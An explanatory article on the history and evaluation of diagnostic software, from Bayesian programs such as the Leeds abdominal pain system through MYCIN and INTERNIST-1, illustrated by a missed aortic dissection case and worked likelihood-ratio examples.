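# Diagnostic software before and after large language models: differential diagnosis programs, symptom checkers and chatbots

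## What a differential diagnosis is and how diagnostic software is judged

Diagnostic software takes in facts about a patient and suggests diseases that might explain them. The idea dates from 1959, and working programs for doctors followed in the 1960s. Versions for the public appeared in the 1990s. Since late 2022 many people, including doctors, have put the same questions to large language models (LLMs), programs trained on very large amounts of text that take in and produce free text. These generations of software work in very different ways, but they all produce a differential diagnosis, the ranked list of diseases that could explain a patient's findings. A finding is any symptom (something the patient describes), sign (something a clinician observes on examination) or test result that the patient has or lacks. Absent findings matter because, for example, the lack of a fever can make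 an infection less likely.

### One patient with chest pain

One evening a fit 54-year-old man named Richard felt a sudden, severe pain in his chest while lifting weights at the gym, and he felt sick and faint. By the time he got home the pain had moved to his upper back, and it then faded. His case comes from *Delayed recognition of acute aortic dissection*, the report of an investigation by the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, which examined patient safety failures in England. Its successor, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), now publishes the report.

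*Pleuritic Chest Pain in a Young Female*, an article for emergency staff, lists benign causes of chest pain that include muscle and joint pain, acid reflux and spasm of the gullet. The dangerous causes include a heart attack, a blood clot in the lung (pulmonary embolism), a collapsed lung and damage to the wall of the aorta, the main artery leaving the heart. The dangerous causes are relatively rare, but a useful list of possible diagnoses has to include them alongside the likelier ones.

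At 21:21, more than an hour after Richard reached hospital, a senior nurse practitioner wrote down three possibilities: musculoskeletal pain, a chest infection or pain from the heart. He doubted the muscle explanation because neither pressing on the chest nor movement brought the pain back. Two hours later a doctor from the medical team, who had seen a similar case before, suspected an aortic dissection, a tear in the inner layer of the aorta that lets blood force apart the layers of the wall. She asked for the blood pressure in both arms. The readings differed by 23 points, and a scan just after midnight confirmed the tear. Richard's heart stopped in the ambulance taking him to a specialist hospital, and he died that night.

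The first list was reasonable. HSSIB's report estimates that only about one in 400 people who come to an emergency department with chest pain has a dissection, and that an average English department sees about 15 cases a year. The problem came later. In the US National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), an expert committee described diagnosis as a cycle in which clinicians start with a fairly broad list, narrow it as information comes in, and check whether the leading candidate explains the signs and symptoms. Narrowing the list cannot add a disease that nobody has thought of. While Richard waited, a blood test for clotting activity came back at more than 13 times the upper limit of normal. The emergency staff saw this as a reason for concern and for a second opinion, but they did not mention dissection in their notes.

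Doctors report this kind of omission often. Schiff, Hasan and colleagues (2009), in *Diagnostic Error in Medicine*, asked US doctors to describe diagnostic mistakes they had made or seen, and sorted 583 cases by the step that went wrong. Failure or delay in considering the disease was the largest single fault, at 19% of all cases and 24% of the major ones. For pulmonary embolism it was 46%. The survey relied on memory, and the researchers could not check patients' records, so the figures show a pattern and not a rate for medicine as a whole. They also put a ceiling on what a better list could achieve. Faults in testing, such as tests that nobody ordered, misread results and results that nobody followed up, made up 44% of the cases, and a program that only lists diseases will not correct a misread X-ray. (Richard's chest X-ray was one of those: hospital staff took it as normal, and a radiologist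 saw the abnormality the next day.)

Figures for Richard's disease are similar. In *A missed diagnosis of acute aortic syndrome is associated with ischaemic ECG*, Schönbeck, Björkelund and colleagues (2025) traced 98 patients with dissection or closely related damage to the aorta through Swedish emergency departments. Staff missed 16 of them at first. Dissection was not the working diagnosis for any of the 16, and seven had a working diagnosis of a heart attack or a threatened one. The median time to the correct diagnosis was 19 hours for the missed patients, compared with two hours for the others. The working diagnosis was also something else for 10 of the other 82 patients, but a scan revealed the damage, so a good test can make up for a poor list of possible diagnoses if someone orders it.

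*Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* studied ordinary care, an easier setting than emergency departments. Reviewers read the notes of 2,057 consultations in 21 English general practices. They judged that the doctor had possibly, probably or certainly missed a chance to make a correct or timely diagnosis in 4.3% of the consultations, and that 37% of those misses led to moderate or severe avoidable harm.

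### Software for clinicians and software for the public

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, anything from a drug alert to a suggested diagnosis. A differential diagnosis generator is a type of clinical decision support system that turns a patient's findings into a list of possible diseases. Riches, Panagioti and colleagues (2016), in *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, a review of 36 articles, require only that such a tool serve health professionals and use at least two items of patient data. A symptom checker is software for the public that asks about symptoms and suggests causes, a level of care, or both. A chatbot built on an LLM can serve as a differential diagnosis generator or a symptom checker, depending on the user.

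Who uses the software matters because its list of diagnoses is only a set of suggestions, and somebody has to test them. Clinicians can press on the chest, compare the pulses, order a scan, and rule out whatever does not fit. People at home mostly have only their own sensations to go on. Richard's first contact with the health service was much like a session with a symptom checker, a telephone call in which a handler took him through a series of questions. She asked whether the pain had been sudden, agonising, ripping or tearing, the classic description of a dissection. He told her how long it had been severe, but not what it felt like. Later he agreed that it felt crushing, aching or like a tight band, which suggests the heart. She sent an ambulance, which was right. She also told him to take aspirin, the usual first aid for a suspected heart attack, and he had no way of knowing that it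 can worsen the bleeding from a torn aorta.

Clinicians are free to reject a program's advice, but they sometimes reject advice that is correct. In two of the studies that Riches and colleagues reviewed, the program listed the correct diagnosis and the clinicians ignored it.

### How much one finding should change the odds

The standard way to rank the diagnoses on a list is to use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The calculation starts with the prior, or pre-test probability, which is how likely the disease was before the new finding, and updates it using the finding's likelihood ratio. *Refining Clinical Diagnosis with Likelihood Ratios* (2005), a short tutorial, defines this ratio as the percentage of ill people with a given result divided by the percentage of well people with the same result. A ratio of 1 means that the finding is equally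 common in both groups and does not change the probability. The makers of the statistics program MedCalc count a ratio above 10 or below 0.1 as strong evidence.

The arithmetic is simplest in odds, where a probability p becomes p / (1 − p):

post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

A finding with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the probability of a disease from a prior of 2% to about 17%. The prior odds are 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.0204. Multiplying by 10 gives posterior odds of about 0.204, which correspond to a probability of 0.204 / 1.204.

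This probability is much lower than many people expect, and counting patients shows why. Of 1,000 such patients, 20 have the disease and 980 do not. Suppose the finding occurs in 50% of those with the disease (its sensitivity) and is absent in 95% of those without it (its specificity), which makes the ratio 50 / 5 = 10. Then 10 patients with the disease have the finding, as do 49 without it, so only 10 of the 59 patients with the finding, or 17%, have the disease. According to the National Academies' book, most clinicians do not do such calculations, and ignoring how common a disease is is a known error of clinical judgement.

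*Current Understanding of Aortic Dissection* gives a weak or missing pulse a likelihood ratio of 5.7 for dissection, Richard's disease. By the same calculation, that raises the one-in-400 probability from HSSIB's report to only about one in 70. Normal pulses change the probability even less. If about 30% of dissections show the sign, its absence lowers the probability from one in 400 to roughly one in 540. A program that combines many findings repeats the multiplication for each, as the earliest programs did, so it doesn't have to rely on any single finding.

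Probability alone is a poor guide to action, however. A 1 in 70 chance of a pulled muscle calls for no action, but the same chance of a torn aorta (aortic dissection) may well justify a scan, because the disease kills quickly and surgery can save the patient. A list ordered strictly by probability would still put dissection near the bottom for most people with chest pain, so designers must decide how much higher to rank a disease because it is dangerous.

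### What the tests measure

The usual score for a list is top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k entries. The same program can look weak or strong depending on k. One early program in the review by Riches and colleagues put the correct disease first in 28% of cases and in the top ten in 68%. Many of the studies they collected set no limit and counted a success wherever the disease appeared on the list, and for some older programs the lists averaged more than 40 entries. Riches and colleagues declined to call the result "accuracy" in the sense used for medical tests, because a longer list scores better but is less useful to a busy doctor. Top-k accuracy also ignores how dangerous a missed disease is, so leaving out a torn aorta lowers the score no more than leaving out a pulled muscle.

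Triage means deciding how urgently a person needs care and where. Triage accuracy is the share of cases in which the software's advice matches the level of care in a reference answer, which usually comes from clinicians. Under-triage is advice to seek less urgent care than the person needs, and over-triage is advice to seek more. Triage accuracy does not distinguish between these errors. Suppose that 10 of 100 people need an ambulance and the other 90 can safely stay at home. Software that tells everyone to stay at home is 90% accurate but under-triages every emergency. Sending an ambulance to all 100 would under-triage nobody but reduce accuracy to 10%.

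Triage can be good even when the diagnosis is wrong. The ambulance crew thought Richard's pain was muscular but took him to hospital anyway, to rule out a heart attack. Good triage also does not guarantee prompt care. The hospital's triage software gave him the second-highest of five priorities, which meant someone should see him within ten minutes, but the nurse practitioner took over his care about half an hour later.

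Patient outcomes include whether people survive, how soon treatment starts, and what complications and unnecessary procedures they go through. Outcomes matter more than any other measure, but researchers report them least. The National Academies' committee observed that most evidence on diagnostic tests of any sort concerns their accuracy, not their effect on patients. Outcomes are hard to study partly because detecting a difference can take many patients. In the Swedish study, 38% of the patients whom staff had missed died within 90 days, compared with 18% of the others, but the study had only 98 patients, so even a gap that wide could have been due to chance.

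Much of the evidence on diagnostic software comes instead from vignettes, written patient cases with a known answer. Vignettes let researchers test many programs and doctors on the same rare and dangerous diseases at no risk to anyone, and a program that fails on them has a real gap. But whoever wrote the case has already questioned and examined the patient and decided which findings to include. A vignette of Richard's illness would give the sudden onset, the move to the back and the unequal blood pressures in three lines, but the nurse practitioner saw a man who looked well and described a sensation as if he had been coughing too much. So a high score cannot show that users would enter the right findings or act sensibly on the answer. Testing a program mostly on rare diseases also gives little information about false alarms among ordinary patients. Real cases don't show how clinicians would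 use the software either if researchers enter them afterwards from the notes. Only three of the 36 articles in the review by Riches and colleagues described clinicians using the software in real time.

### Four ways to do harm

Safety, for software of this kind, means avoiding four different harms, and a change that reduces one can easily increase another.

The most obvious harm comes from missing a dangerous disease. The software may leave the disease off its list or rank it too low for anyone to notice. Treatment for the wrong disease can then add to the harm. HSSIB's report cites a study of 66 patients with aortic disease in which major bleeding occurred in 38% of those whose clinicians had mistaken the illness for a heart problem and given anti-clotting drugs, compared with 13% of the others.

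Patients can also get care too late even when their diagnosis is eventually right. A symptom checker causes this directly when it under-triages, meaning it recommends less urgent care than the patient needs. The harm from a delay depends on the disease. Someone with acid reflux can wait a week, but *Delayed Diagnosis of Aortic Dissection*, a review of earlier research, reports that patients with a tear in the part of the aorta nearest the heart die at a rate of about 0.5% an hour over the first two days if they do not have an operation.

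Cautious software causes needless tests and visits. In the worked example above, 49 healthy people have a finding that points to the disease, and software tuned to miss nothing would send all of them for a further test. Some tests carry risks, and the National Academies' committee warned that a false positive can set off a series of further tests and sometimes lead to treatment for a disease the patient does not have. It is unclear whether generators make doctors order more tests, since the few studies that Riches and colleagues found had conflicting results.

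Wrong advice can also lead a clinician to abandon a correct judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it. Testing the software alone cannot detect this harm, so researchers have to record what the clinician thought before and after seeing the advice. In one such study, of the internal medicine programs Iliad and QMR, clinicians dropped the correct diagnosis from their own list after consulting the program in about 6% of cases. A randomised trial that did not involve software suggests how this might happen. In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, which used simulated patients, participants given a wrong diagnosis beforehand often ended with a wrong one. Those given any diagnosis, right or wrong, asked the patient fewer questions. A list of several diagnoses might discourage questions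 less than a single diagnosis does, but a user who reads only the top entry is in much the same position as those participants.

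## Bayes' theorem and the first diagnostic programs, 1959 to 1986

In July 1959 *Science* published *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis* by Robert Ledley, a dentist who had turned to physics and computing, and Lee Lusted, a radiologist. Ledley and Lusted (1959) divided the work of diagnosis among three branches of mathematics. The doctor first uses symbolic logic and medical knowledge to rule out diseases that do not fit the patient's findings, then uses probability, through Bayes' theorem, to rank the diseases that remain. Value theory, the mathematics of choosing between uncertain outcomes, helps the doctor pick a treatment.

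The second step needs more arithmetic than anyone can do at the bedside, but a computer can do it. In *The Use of Electronic Computers to Aid in Medical Diagnosis*, a companion article published in November 1959, Ledley and Lusted explained that computers could make quantitative methods of differential diagnosis available to doctors and help them compare courses of action. They added that few people had published results and that the methods still needed much testing under practical conditions. Within two years a team in Salt Lake City had applied the theorem to congenital heart disease.

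### Multiplying the evidence

To apply Bayes' theorem directly to a set of findings, a program needs to know how often that exact combination occurs in each disease. No hospital has enough patients to measure this for every combination. The abdominal pain program that surgeons in Leeds built around 1970 used 36 items of information, which could combine in almost 69 billion ways even if each had only two possible answers.

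Early programmers avoided the problem by assuming that findings are independent given the disease. Among patients with appendicitis, for example, those with one finding would be no more or less likely than the rest to have another. The frequency of a combination is then the product of the separate frequencies. For 36 yes-or-no items and seven diseases, a program needs only 252 frequencies, which can be estimated from a few hundred patients. It can then multiply the pre-test odds by the likelihood ratio of each finding in turn.

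The most common problem in abdominal surgery is telling appendicitis from non-specific abdominal pain. Appendicitis is an inflammation of the appendix, which can burst if surgeons wait too long. Non-specific pain has no cause that doctors can find, and it usually goes away by itself. The figures in the example below are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Finding | Appendicitis | Non-specific pain | Likelihood ratio |
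|---|---|---|---|
| Pain has moved to the lower right of the abdomen | 60% | 15% | 4 |
| Guarding (muscles tense under the examiner's hand) | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Rebound tenderness (pain as the hand lifts away) | 60% | 20% | 3 |

If a ward admits one patient with appendicitis for every two with non-specific pain, the pre-test odds are 0.5, a probability of 33%. For a patient with all three findings, the post-test odds are 0.5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 18, a probability of 18/19, or about 95%.

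That figure is too high, because guarding and rebound tenderness often have the same cause, irritation of the lining of the abdomen, so a patient with one tends to have the other. Under the independence assumption, the two would occur together in 36% of patients with appendicitis (0.6 × 0.6) and in 4% of the others, a ratio of 9. If they really occur together in 50% and 15%, a ratio of about 3.3, the correct odds are 0.5 × 4 × 3.3, or about 6.7, and the probability is 87%. A doctor who reads 95% would expect to be wrong about one in 20 such patients, but would be wrong about roughly one in eight.

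When the findings are absent, the program underestimates the probability of disease instead. For a patient with none of the three, it would put appendicitis at about 6% when the correct figure is nearly 9%. The error also grows with the number of overlapping findings. Five signs of the same inflammation, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would together multiply the odds by 243.

The exaggeration often leaves the ranking of diseases unchanged. Appendicitis heads the list in the example whether its probability is 95% or 87%, so a program can be right about the most likely disease very often even if its probabilities shouldn't be taken literally. The exaggeration matters when a surgeon uses the probability itself, for instance by operating on every patient above 90%.

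### Leeds, 1971

A group led by Tim de Dombal, a surgeon at the University of Leeds, developed the Leeds program. According to Hasman's commentary on the work, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, the group checked whether different clinicians recorded each item in the same way, and left out the items on which clinicians disagreed too much. The group also tested the program using clinicians' estimates of how often each finding occurs in each disease, instead of counts from real patients, and it did significantly worse with the estimates.

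De Dombal's group then tested the program on 304 new patients, admitted as emergencies to one surgical unit at Leeds General Infirmary between January and the start of December 1971 with abdominal pain that had begun within the previous week. A registrar, a surgeon in the middle years of training, questioned and examined each patient. The group entered the registrar's findings into the program, which gave a probability for each of seven conditions, and kept the result from the doctors in charge. Later they compared the condition the program rated most probable with the final diagnosis, which in most cases of disease came from an operation.

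The program was right in 279 cases, or 91.8%. The most senior clinician to see each patient was right in 242, or 79.6%. Registrars were right in 77.0% and house surgeons, the most junior doctors on the unit, in 72.2% of the cases for which they gave a diagnosis. The program could not have been right in ten of its 25 failures, because eight patients had conditions that were not on its list and two had doctors who could not agree on the findings.

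Most of the gap came from distinguishing appendicitis from non-specific pain. The senior clinicians diagnosed appendicitis in 27 of the 149 patients with non-specific pain, and the program did so in six. Surgeons opened the abdomens of more than 20 patients who turned out not to need surgery, while six patients with appendicitis waited more than eight hours under observation. The program identified 84 of the 85 patients with appendicitis.

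Some features of the test favoured the clinicians. The senior doctor, for instance, often saw the patient hours after the registrar, when the signs had become clearer. The program had advantages too, because its developers ran the test in their own hospital and it had only seven diagnoses to choose from, one of which was correct for almost half the patients. Surgeons collected every finding it used by questioning and examining patients, so the result shows that the program combined findings better than the doctors did, but not who would collect them better. Since nobody acted on the program's advice, the study could not show whether patients would benefit.

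### Eight hospitals, 1986

*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) tested that in a much larger study, with de Dombal again among the researchers. They put the program on desktop computers in eight English hospitals, where more than 250 doctors took part, and compared 4,075 patients from a baseline period with 12,662 seen after the computers arrived. By then the program drew on data from 6,000 patients in 13 countries.

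The first doctor to see the patient, usually a junior one, made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases at baseline and 65.3% afterwards. The share of appendicitis patients whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Operations that found nothing needing emergency surgery fell by almost half. Serious management mistakes, such as delaying a necessary operation by a day, fell from 0.9% of patients to 0.2%. The death rate fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

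The 1971 study could not measure outcomes like these. But Adams and colleagues' comparison of before and after cannot separate the computer's effect from that of anything else that changed in the meantime, including doctors taking more care because somebody was watching. Some of the rise in accuracy came from doctors recording a diagnosis more often. Adams and colleagues counted a missing diagnosis as an error, and the share of patients for whom the first doctor wrote none fell from 14% to 2%. Firm but wrong diagnoses also fell, from 44.0% to 31.3%. In *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, a review for Britain's National Health Service, Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006) regarded the work as eight separate studies with different protocols, which Adams and colleagues should not have pooled, and excluded it from their assessment of effects on patients.

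### The program, the form or the feedback

Doctors who used the computer also filled in a structured, printed form listing what to ask and what to look for, and some received regular feedback on how often their diagnoses had proved right. Either the form or the feedback could improve a junior doctor's performance without the computer.

To separate the effects of the forms, the computer and feedback, Adams and colleagues divided 112 doctors at four of the hospitals into groups that used different parts of the package. Accuracy rose from 45.7% at baseline to 56.7% with forms alone, and to 64.8% with forms and the computer. Where doctors also had feedback, every hospital averaged 68% or more. By these figures, the forms accounted for 11 percentage points of the improvement and the computer for another eight. The researchers called it facile to give the computer all the credit, because the package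 as a whole had encouraged inexperienced doctors to do the work properly.

The sharpest critic was Graham Sutton, who had worked with a Scottish group using such programs. In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989), a review of the field, he accepted that patients had fared better after hospitals introduced the system. But he attributed much of the improvement to the forms and some to the feedback, and urged researchers to concentrate on those. He considered the program itself less accurate than clinicians.

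Two later observations complicate his case. In some hospitals that lost the computer but kept the forms, the rates of burst appendix and needless surgery moved back towards their old levels. De Dombal, Dallos and McAdam (1991), in *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care*, compared the methods in 12,506 patients at two hospitals. They again found that forms plus computer advice did better than forms alone, but also that forms plus a computer teaching package did at least as well as forms plus advice on each patient. If so, much of the computer's benefit came from training, and a trained doctor might no longer need a calculation for every patient.

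Only one randomised trial bears directly on the dispute. It randomly assigned doctors to work with no aid, with forms, with forms and the program's output, or with both and feedback, and the doctors saw 5,193 patients between them. Liu and colleagues recalculated the results. Unaided doctors recognised 28.4% of the appendicitis cases, compared with 42.4% to 47.9% in the other three groups. This difference was large, but with far fewer doctors than patients, it was not statistically significant. Unaided doctors admitted 42.8% of their patients to hospital, compared with 34.2% to 38.5% in the other groups, a statistically significant difference. Forms alone lowered admissions. The four groups showed no detectable difference in burst appendixes or needless operations, the two outcomes that had improved so much in 1986.

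The trial measured the effect of offering the tools, and doctors used the computer in only half of the cases where they could have, so the trial may understate what the program can do. Even so, Sutton's claim for the forms is better supported than any claim for the computer. The forms helped in every comparison, while the evidence that the program's calculations gave patients an added benefit all comes from non-randomised studies. Liu and colleagues estimated, on stated assumptions, that a paper checklist would be 100 to 900 times as cost-effective as the computer.

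### Why one hospital's probabilities misled another

The program itself was right in 68.2% of the cases that doctors ran through it in the 1986 study, compared with 91.8% in 1971. Adams and colleagues pointed out that the 1971 study had relied on registrars, while theirs relied on more junior doctors. Other tests suggest that inexperience was not the only reason.

One of them took place in the same Leeds hospital. Wilson, Wilson and colleagues (1977), in *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department*, tried the program on 1,196 emergency patients instead of on a surgical ward. Doctors using a structured case sheet were right in 65.6% of cases, and the program in 65%. In Scotland, Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, compared the program with clinicians on 6,962 cases from three hospitals. The program was right in 48% to 59% of cases,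 depending on the hospital, and the clinicians in 65%. One objection is that the version he tested did not recognise gynaecological or urinary causes of pain, but his amended program reached only 56% to 62%.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern across many tools for abdominal pain. They compared the tools by the diagnostic odds ratio, which divides the odds of a positive result in people with the disease by the odds in people without it. The ratio was about eight times as high in tests at the hospital that had developed the tool as in tests elsewhere. It was three times as high when developers tested their own tool as when outsiders did. Because these comparisons involve different tools and patients, they do not isolate the effect of moving one program to a new place.

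Part of the reason is that the pre-test odds depend on which patients general practitioners refer and which ones the emergency department sends home. Before the computers arrived in the 1986 study, non-specific pain accounted for 51% of the patients at Leeds General Infirmary and 67% at Whipps Cross Hospital in London. In the worked example, the ward saw one case of appendicitis for every two of non-specific pain. In an emergency department where the ratio is one to eight, the correct probability for a patient with all three findings drops from 87% to about 62%. A program using the ward's figures would still print 95%.

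A hospital that counts its own diagnoses can easily supply new pre-test odds. The likelihood ratios are harder to correct because they depend on how doctors define each finding. Suppose doctors at a second hospital record guarding whenever the muscles tense even slightly, and so find it in 80% of patients with appendicitis and 40% of the others. The likelihood ratio for guarding there is 2, but the program still multiplies the odds by 3. Hasman reports that clinicians in different places did interpret the terms differently, and warns that this could make the program dangerous. Hospitals had to train their doctors in the Leeds definitions before they could use the program well.

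A third difficulty was that the program could choose only from the diseases on its list. In Leeds in 1971, fewer than 3% of patients had a condition that was not on the list. In a small study in rural Norway, 18% did, and the doctors there were more accurate than the program, at 65% against 53%. Lengthening the list was not a simple solution, because according to Hasman the program did worse when its developers tried to extend it beyond acute abdominal pain. The frequencies of diseases also change over time, so a table of them goes out of date even in the hospital that compiled it. Perforated peptic ulcer, for example, was the second most common reason for emergency abdominal surgery in Britain in the 1950s but has since become much rarer.

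Many hospitals gave up the program for more ordinary reasons. Seven health districts in north-west England introduced it on trial in 1987, but only two still used it routinely after 12 months (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993, *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*). At one hospital in the 1986 study, use fell from 64% of cases to 10%. Of the 76 doctors who answered a survey after that study, 94% wanted the system to be more widely available, but 30% called it time-consuming when they were busy. Hasman estimates that it took five minutes a patient, or 75 to 100 minutes a day for a doctor seeing 15 to 20 patients. He adds that doctors usually feel sure of their diagnosis and see no reason to check it. In a related study of a program for treating fractures, junior doctors were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses but right less than 60% of the time.

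### MYCIN and reasoning by rules

In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University developed MYCIN, a program that, unlike the work of de Dombal's group, did not rely on counts of patients. It helped doctors identify the bacteria behind serious infections, chiefly of the blood and the lining of the brain, and choose antibiotics. It used several hundred if-then rules that the team had worked out with specialists. One rule was roughly: if a bacterium takes up the Gram stain, is round and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence, at a strength of 0.7, that it is a streptococcus. The program started from the question it had to answer, looked for rules that could answer it, and asked the doctor for the facts those rules required.

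The 0.7 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true) that expresses how strongly a specialist thinks the evidence supports the conclusion. When two rules with positive factors a and b support the same conclusion, MYCIN combines them as a + b × (1 − a). Two rules of strength 0.6 give 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.84. Specialists could state their judgement this way without supplying a full set of probabilities, but overlapping findings were still a problem, because the formula counts a sign twice if both rules respond to it.

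MYCIN's great advantage was that doctors could question it. When the program requested a fact, a doctor could type "why" to see the rule it was trying to apply and the conclusion that rule might support. Typing "how" displayed the rules behind a conclusion it had already reached. These were the rules the program used, so the explanation accurately described the calculation, which a language model's explanation of its own answer may not do. A specialist who disagreed could point to the faulty rule, and the team could correct it.

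MYCIN's advice also did well in a test that Victor Yu and colleagues at Stanford published in 1979. Eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing which had come from the program. They rated 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford faculty members.

Hospitals never used MYCIN in routine care. It ran on a large shared computer with no link to patients' records or laboratory results, so a doctor had to type in the answers to its questions at a terminal, which could take half an hour. Nobody had settled who would be responsible if its advice harmed a patient. It was also useful only to a doctor who already suspected a serious infection, because it covered no other diseases. A team in Pittsburgh had begun INTERNIST-1 in 1972, intending it to cover all of internal medicine.

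## Programs for the whole of internal medicine, 1972 to 1991

MYCIN and the Leeds program could help only once a doctor had narrowed the problem to one area of medicine. Jack Myers, who chaired the department of medicine at the University of Pittsburgh from 1955 to 1970, thought doctors often went wrong earlier. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, he recalls his conviction in those years that internal medicine, the branch that treats adult disease mostly without surgery, had grown too large for any one person to know, and that busy doctors often failed to consider the right disease, especially an unusual one, even when they knew the relevant facts. A computer's memory could handle the size of the subject, and Myers wondered whether it could also help doctors avoid these omissions.

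According to Randolph Miller, who joined the project as a medical student in 1973, Myers had a photographic memory and spent 20 hours a week in the library. In *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, Miller (2010) adds that Myers often described his early career as a time when one person could still master all the established knowledge in the field.

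Harry Pople, the computer scientist who worked with Myers, used the same point to explain why doctors ignored diagnostic software, even though studies often found that it did about as well as experienced clinicians in their own fields. In *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems*, Pople (1982) blamed the programs rather than, as some people did, doctors' conservatism or fear of being replaced by machines. The programs required the doctor to know in advance which set of diseases to choose from, and a doctor who knows that much seldom needs help. Doctors need help when a disease is rare or looks unusual, or when two diseases at once produce a jumble of findings. Even a patient with a single disease usually has a few findings that don't fit it, because someone misremembers an event, an old illness has left traces, or a test result is false. A useful program would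 therefore have to work out which diseases were competing to explain which findings.

To show Pople how he did this, Myers talked his way through dozens of published cases and justified every step, which he compared to psychoanalysis. Colleagues nicknamed the project "Jack in the box". The first program, from 1971, tried to reason from anatomy and physiology as Myers had. It was very slow and often got stuck in loops. Miller reports that its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings, and that it could not settle on an answer when a patient had two unrelated diseases or a stray finding that no disease explained. Pople thought those were the cases that mattered. The team stopped trying to reason from causes and built a simpler program, INTERNIST-1, which compared a patient's findings with lists and added up points. Its basic structure dates from 1972.

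### Three numbers for every finding

INTERNIST-1 used a curated knowledge base of diseases, findings and the links between them. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, reported that it covered more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings after some 15 person-years of work. Each disease had a profile listing the findings that can occur in it. The program used these profiles to list the diseases that might cause each finding.

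Each finding in a profile carried two numbers. Evoking strength, from 0 to 5, is how strongly a doctor who sees the finding should suspect the disease. A 0 means the finding is too common to suggest any particular disease, and a 5 means it occurs in no other disease. Frequency, from 1 (rarely) to 5 (essentially always), is how often patients with the disease have the finding. The two can differ widely. In the profile of alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver caused by drinking, fever has an evoking strength of 0 and a frequency of 4, because most patients with the disease have a fever but so do people with many other illnesses.

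A third number, import, is the same for every disease. It rates from 1 to 5 how important it is to explain the finding. Myers gives loss of appetite an import of 1 and a massively enlarged spleen an import of 5.

The program converted these numbers to points on scales that rise steeply:

| Value | Evoking strength: points gained for each finding the disease explains | Frequency: points lost for each finding on the profile that the patient lacks | Import: points lost for each finding the disease leaves unexplained |
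|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 20 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 15 | 20 |
| 5 | 80 | 30 | 40 |

A disease's score was its gains minus both kinds of loss, plus a bonus if the program had already diagnosed a related disease. Adding points resembles multiplying likelihood ratios, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. But Miller likens evoking strength to a positive predictive value, the share of people with a finding who have the disease, which depends on how common the disease is. INTERNIST-1 therefore in effect gave a common disease credit for being common with every finding it explained, whereas Bayes' theorem counts the prior only once.

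The numbers came from published articles and clinicians' judgement. A contributor, often a medical student, spent two to four weeks on one disease and read between 50 and 250 articles. A finding went into the profile only if two separate groups had reported it from their own patients. Frequencies came from the articles, but most of the evoking strengths came from Myers and other senior clinicians. This was a weakness, because the Leeds program had done worse with clinicians' estimates than with counts of patients. Miller and colleagues acknowledged that in most cases the medical literature held no true figures, and described all three numbers as shorthand for judgement. When the program got a case wrong, Myers changed a profile only if published evidence supported the change, to avoid simply tuning the program to its test cases.

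### A worked example

Suppose a patient has been drinking recently, has jaundice (yellow skin and eyes) and is tender in the upper right of the abdomen, but has no fever. The two diseases under consideration are alcoholic hepatitis and a gallstone blocking the bile duct. The evoking strengths and frequencies below for alcoholic hepatitis are real, but all the gallstone values and every import are invented.

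| Finding | Alcoholic hepatitis | Blocked bile duct (invented values) |
|---|---|---|
| Recent drinking: present | Evoking strength 2: +10 | Not in profile, import 2: −6 |
| Jaundice: present | Evoking strength 1: +4 | Evoking strength 2: +10 |
| Tenderness: present | Evoking strength 2: +10 | Evoking strength 2: +10 |
| Fever: absent | Frequency 4: −15 | Frequency 3: −7 |
| Score | 9 | 7 |

The program then had to decide whether the two diseases were competing explanations or whether the patient might have both. It treated two diseases as competitors if the findings that one left unexplained were a subset of those that the other left unexplained. Here alcoholic hepatitis explains everything the patient has, and the gallstone explains everything except the drinking, so they compete. If the patient also had a hot, swollen big toe, gout would explain the toe but not the jaundice, and hepatitis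 would explain the jaundice but not the toe. Neither set of unexplained findings contains the other, so the program would treat gout as a possible second illness and leave it for later. This rule let INTERNIST-1 form its own differential diagnosis from its whole knowledge base, an ability Pople thought other programs lacked.

Once it had a group of competing diseases, the program compared the two highest scores. If the leader was 90 or more points ahead, or had no competitor, the program concluded that the patient had that disease. Miller and colleagues chose 90 because it is slightly more than the 80 points for a finding unique to one disease. The size of the leader's own score made no difference, so the program could choose a poorly supported disease if its competitors scored much lower.

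If the lead was smaller, the program asked questions, and the size of the lead determined which ones. If the runner-up was 46 to 89 points behind, it asked about findings that point specifically to the leading disease. If five or more diseases were within 45 points of the top, it asked about findings that those diseases nearly always produce, since each "no" could eliminate several of them. If two to four diseases were that close, it asked questions whose answers would widen the gaps between their scores. It asked about the patient's history first, then the physical examination, and then laboratory tests, starting with the cheap and safe ones.

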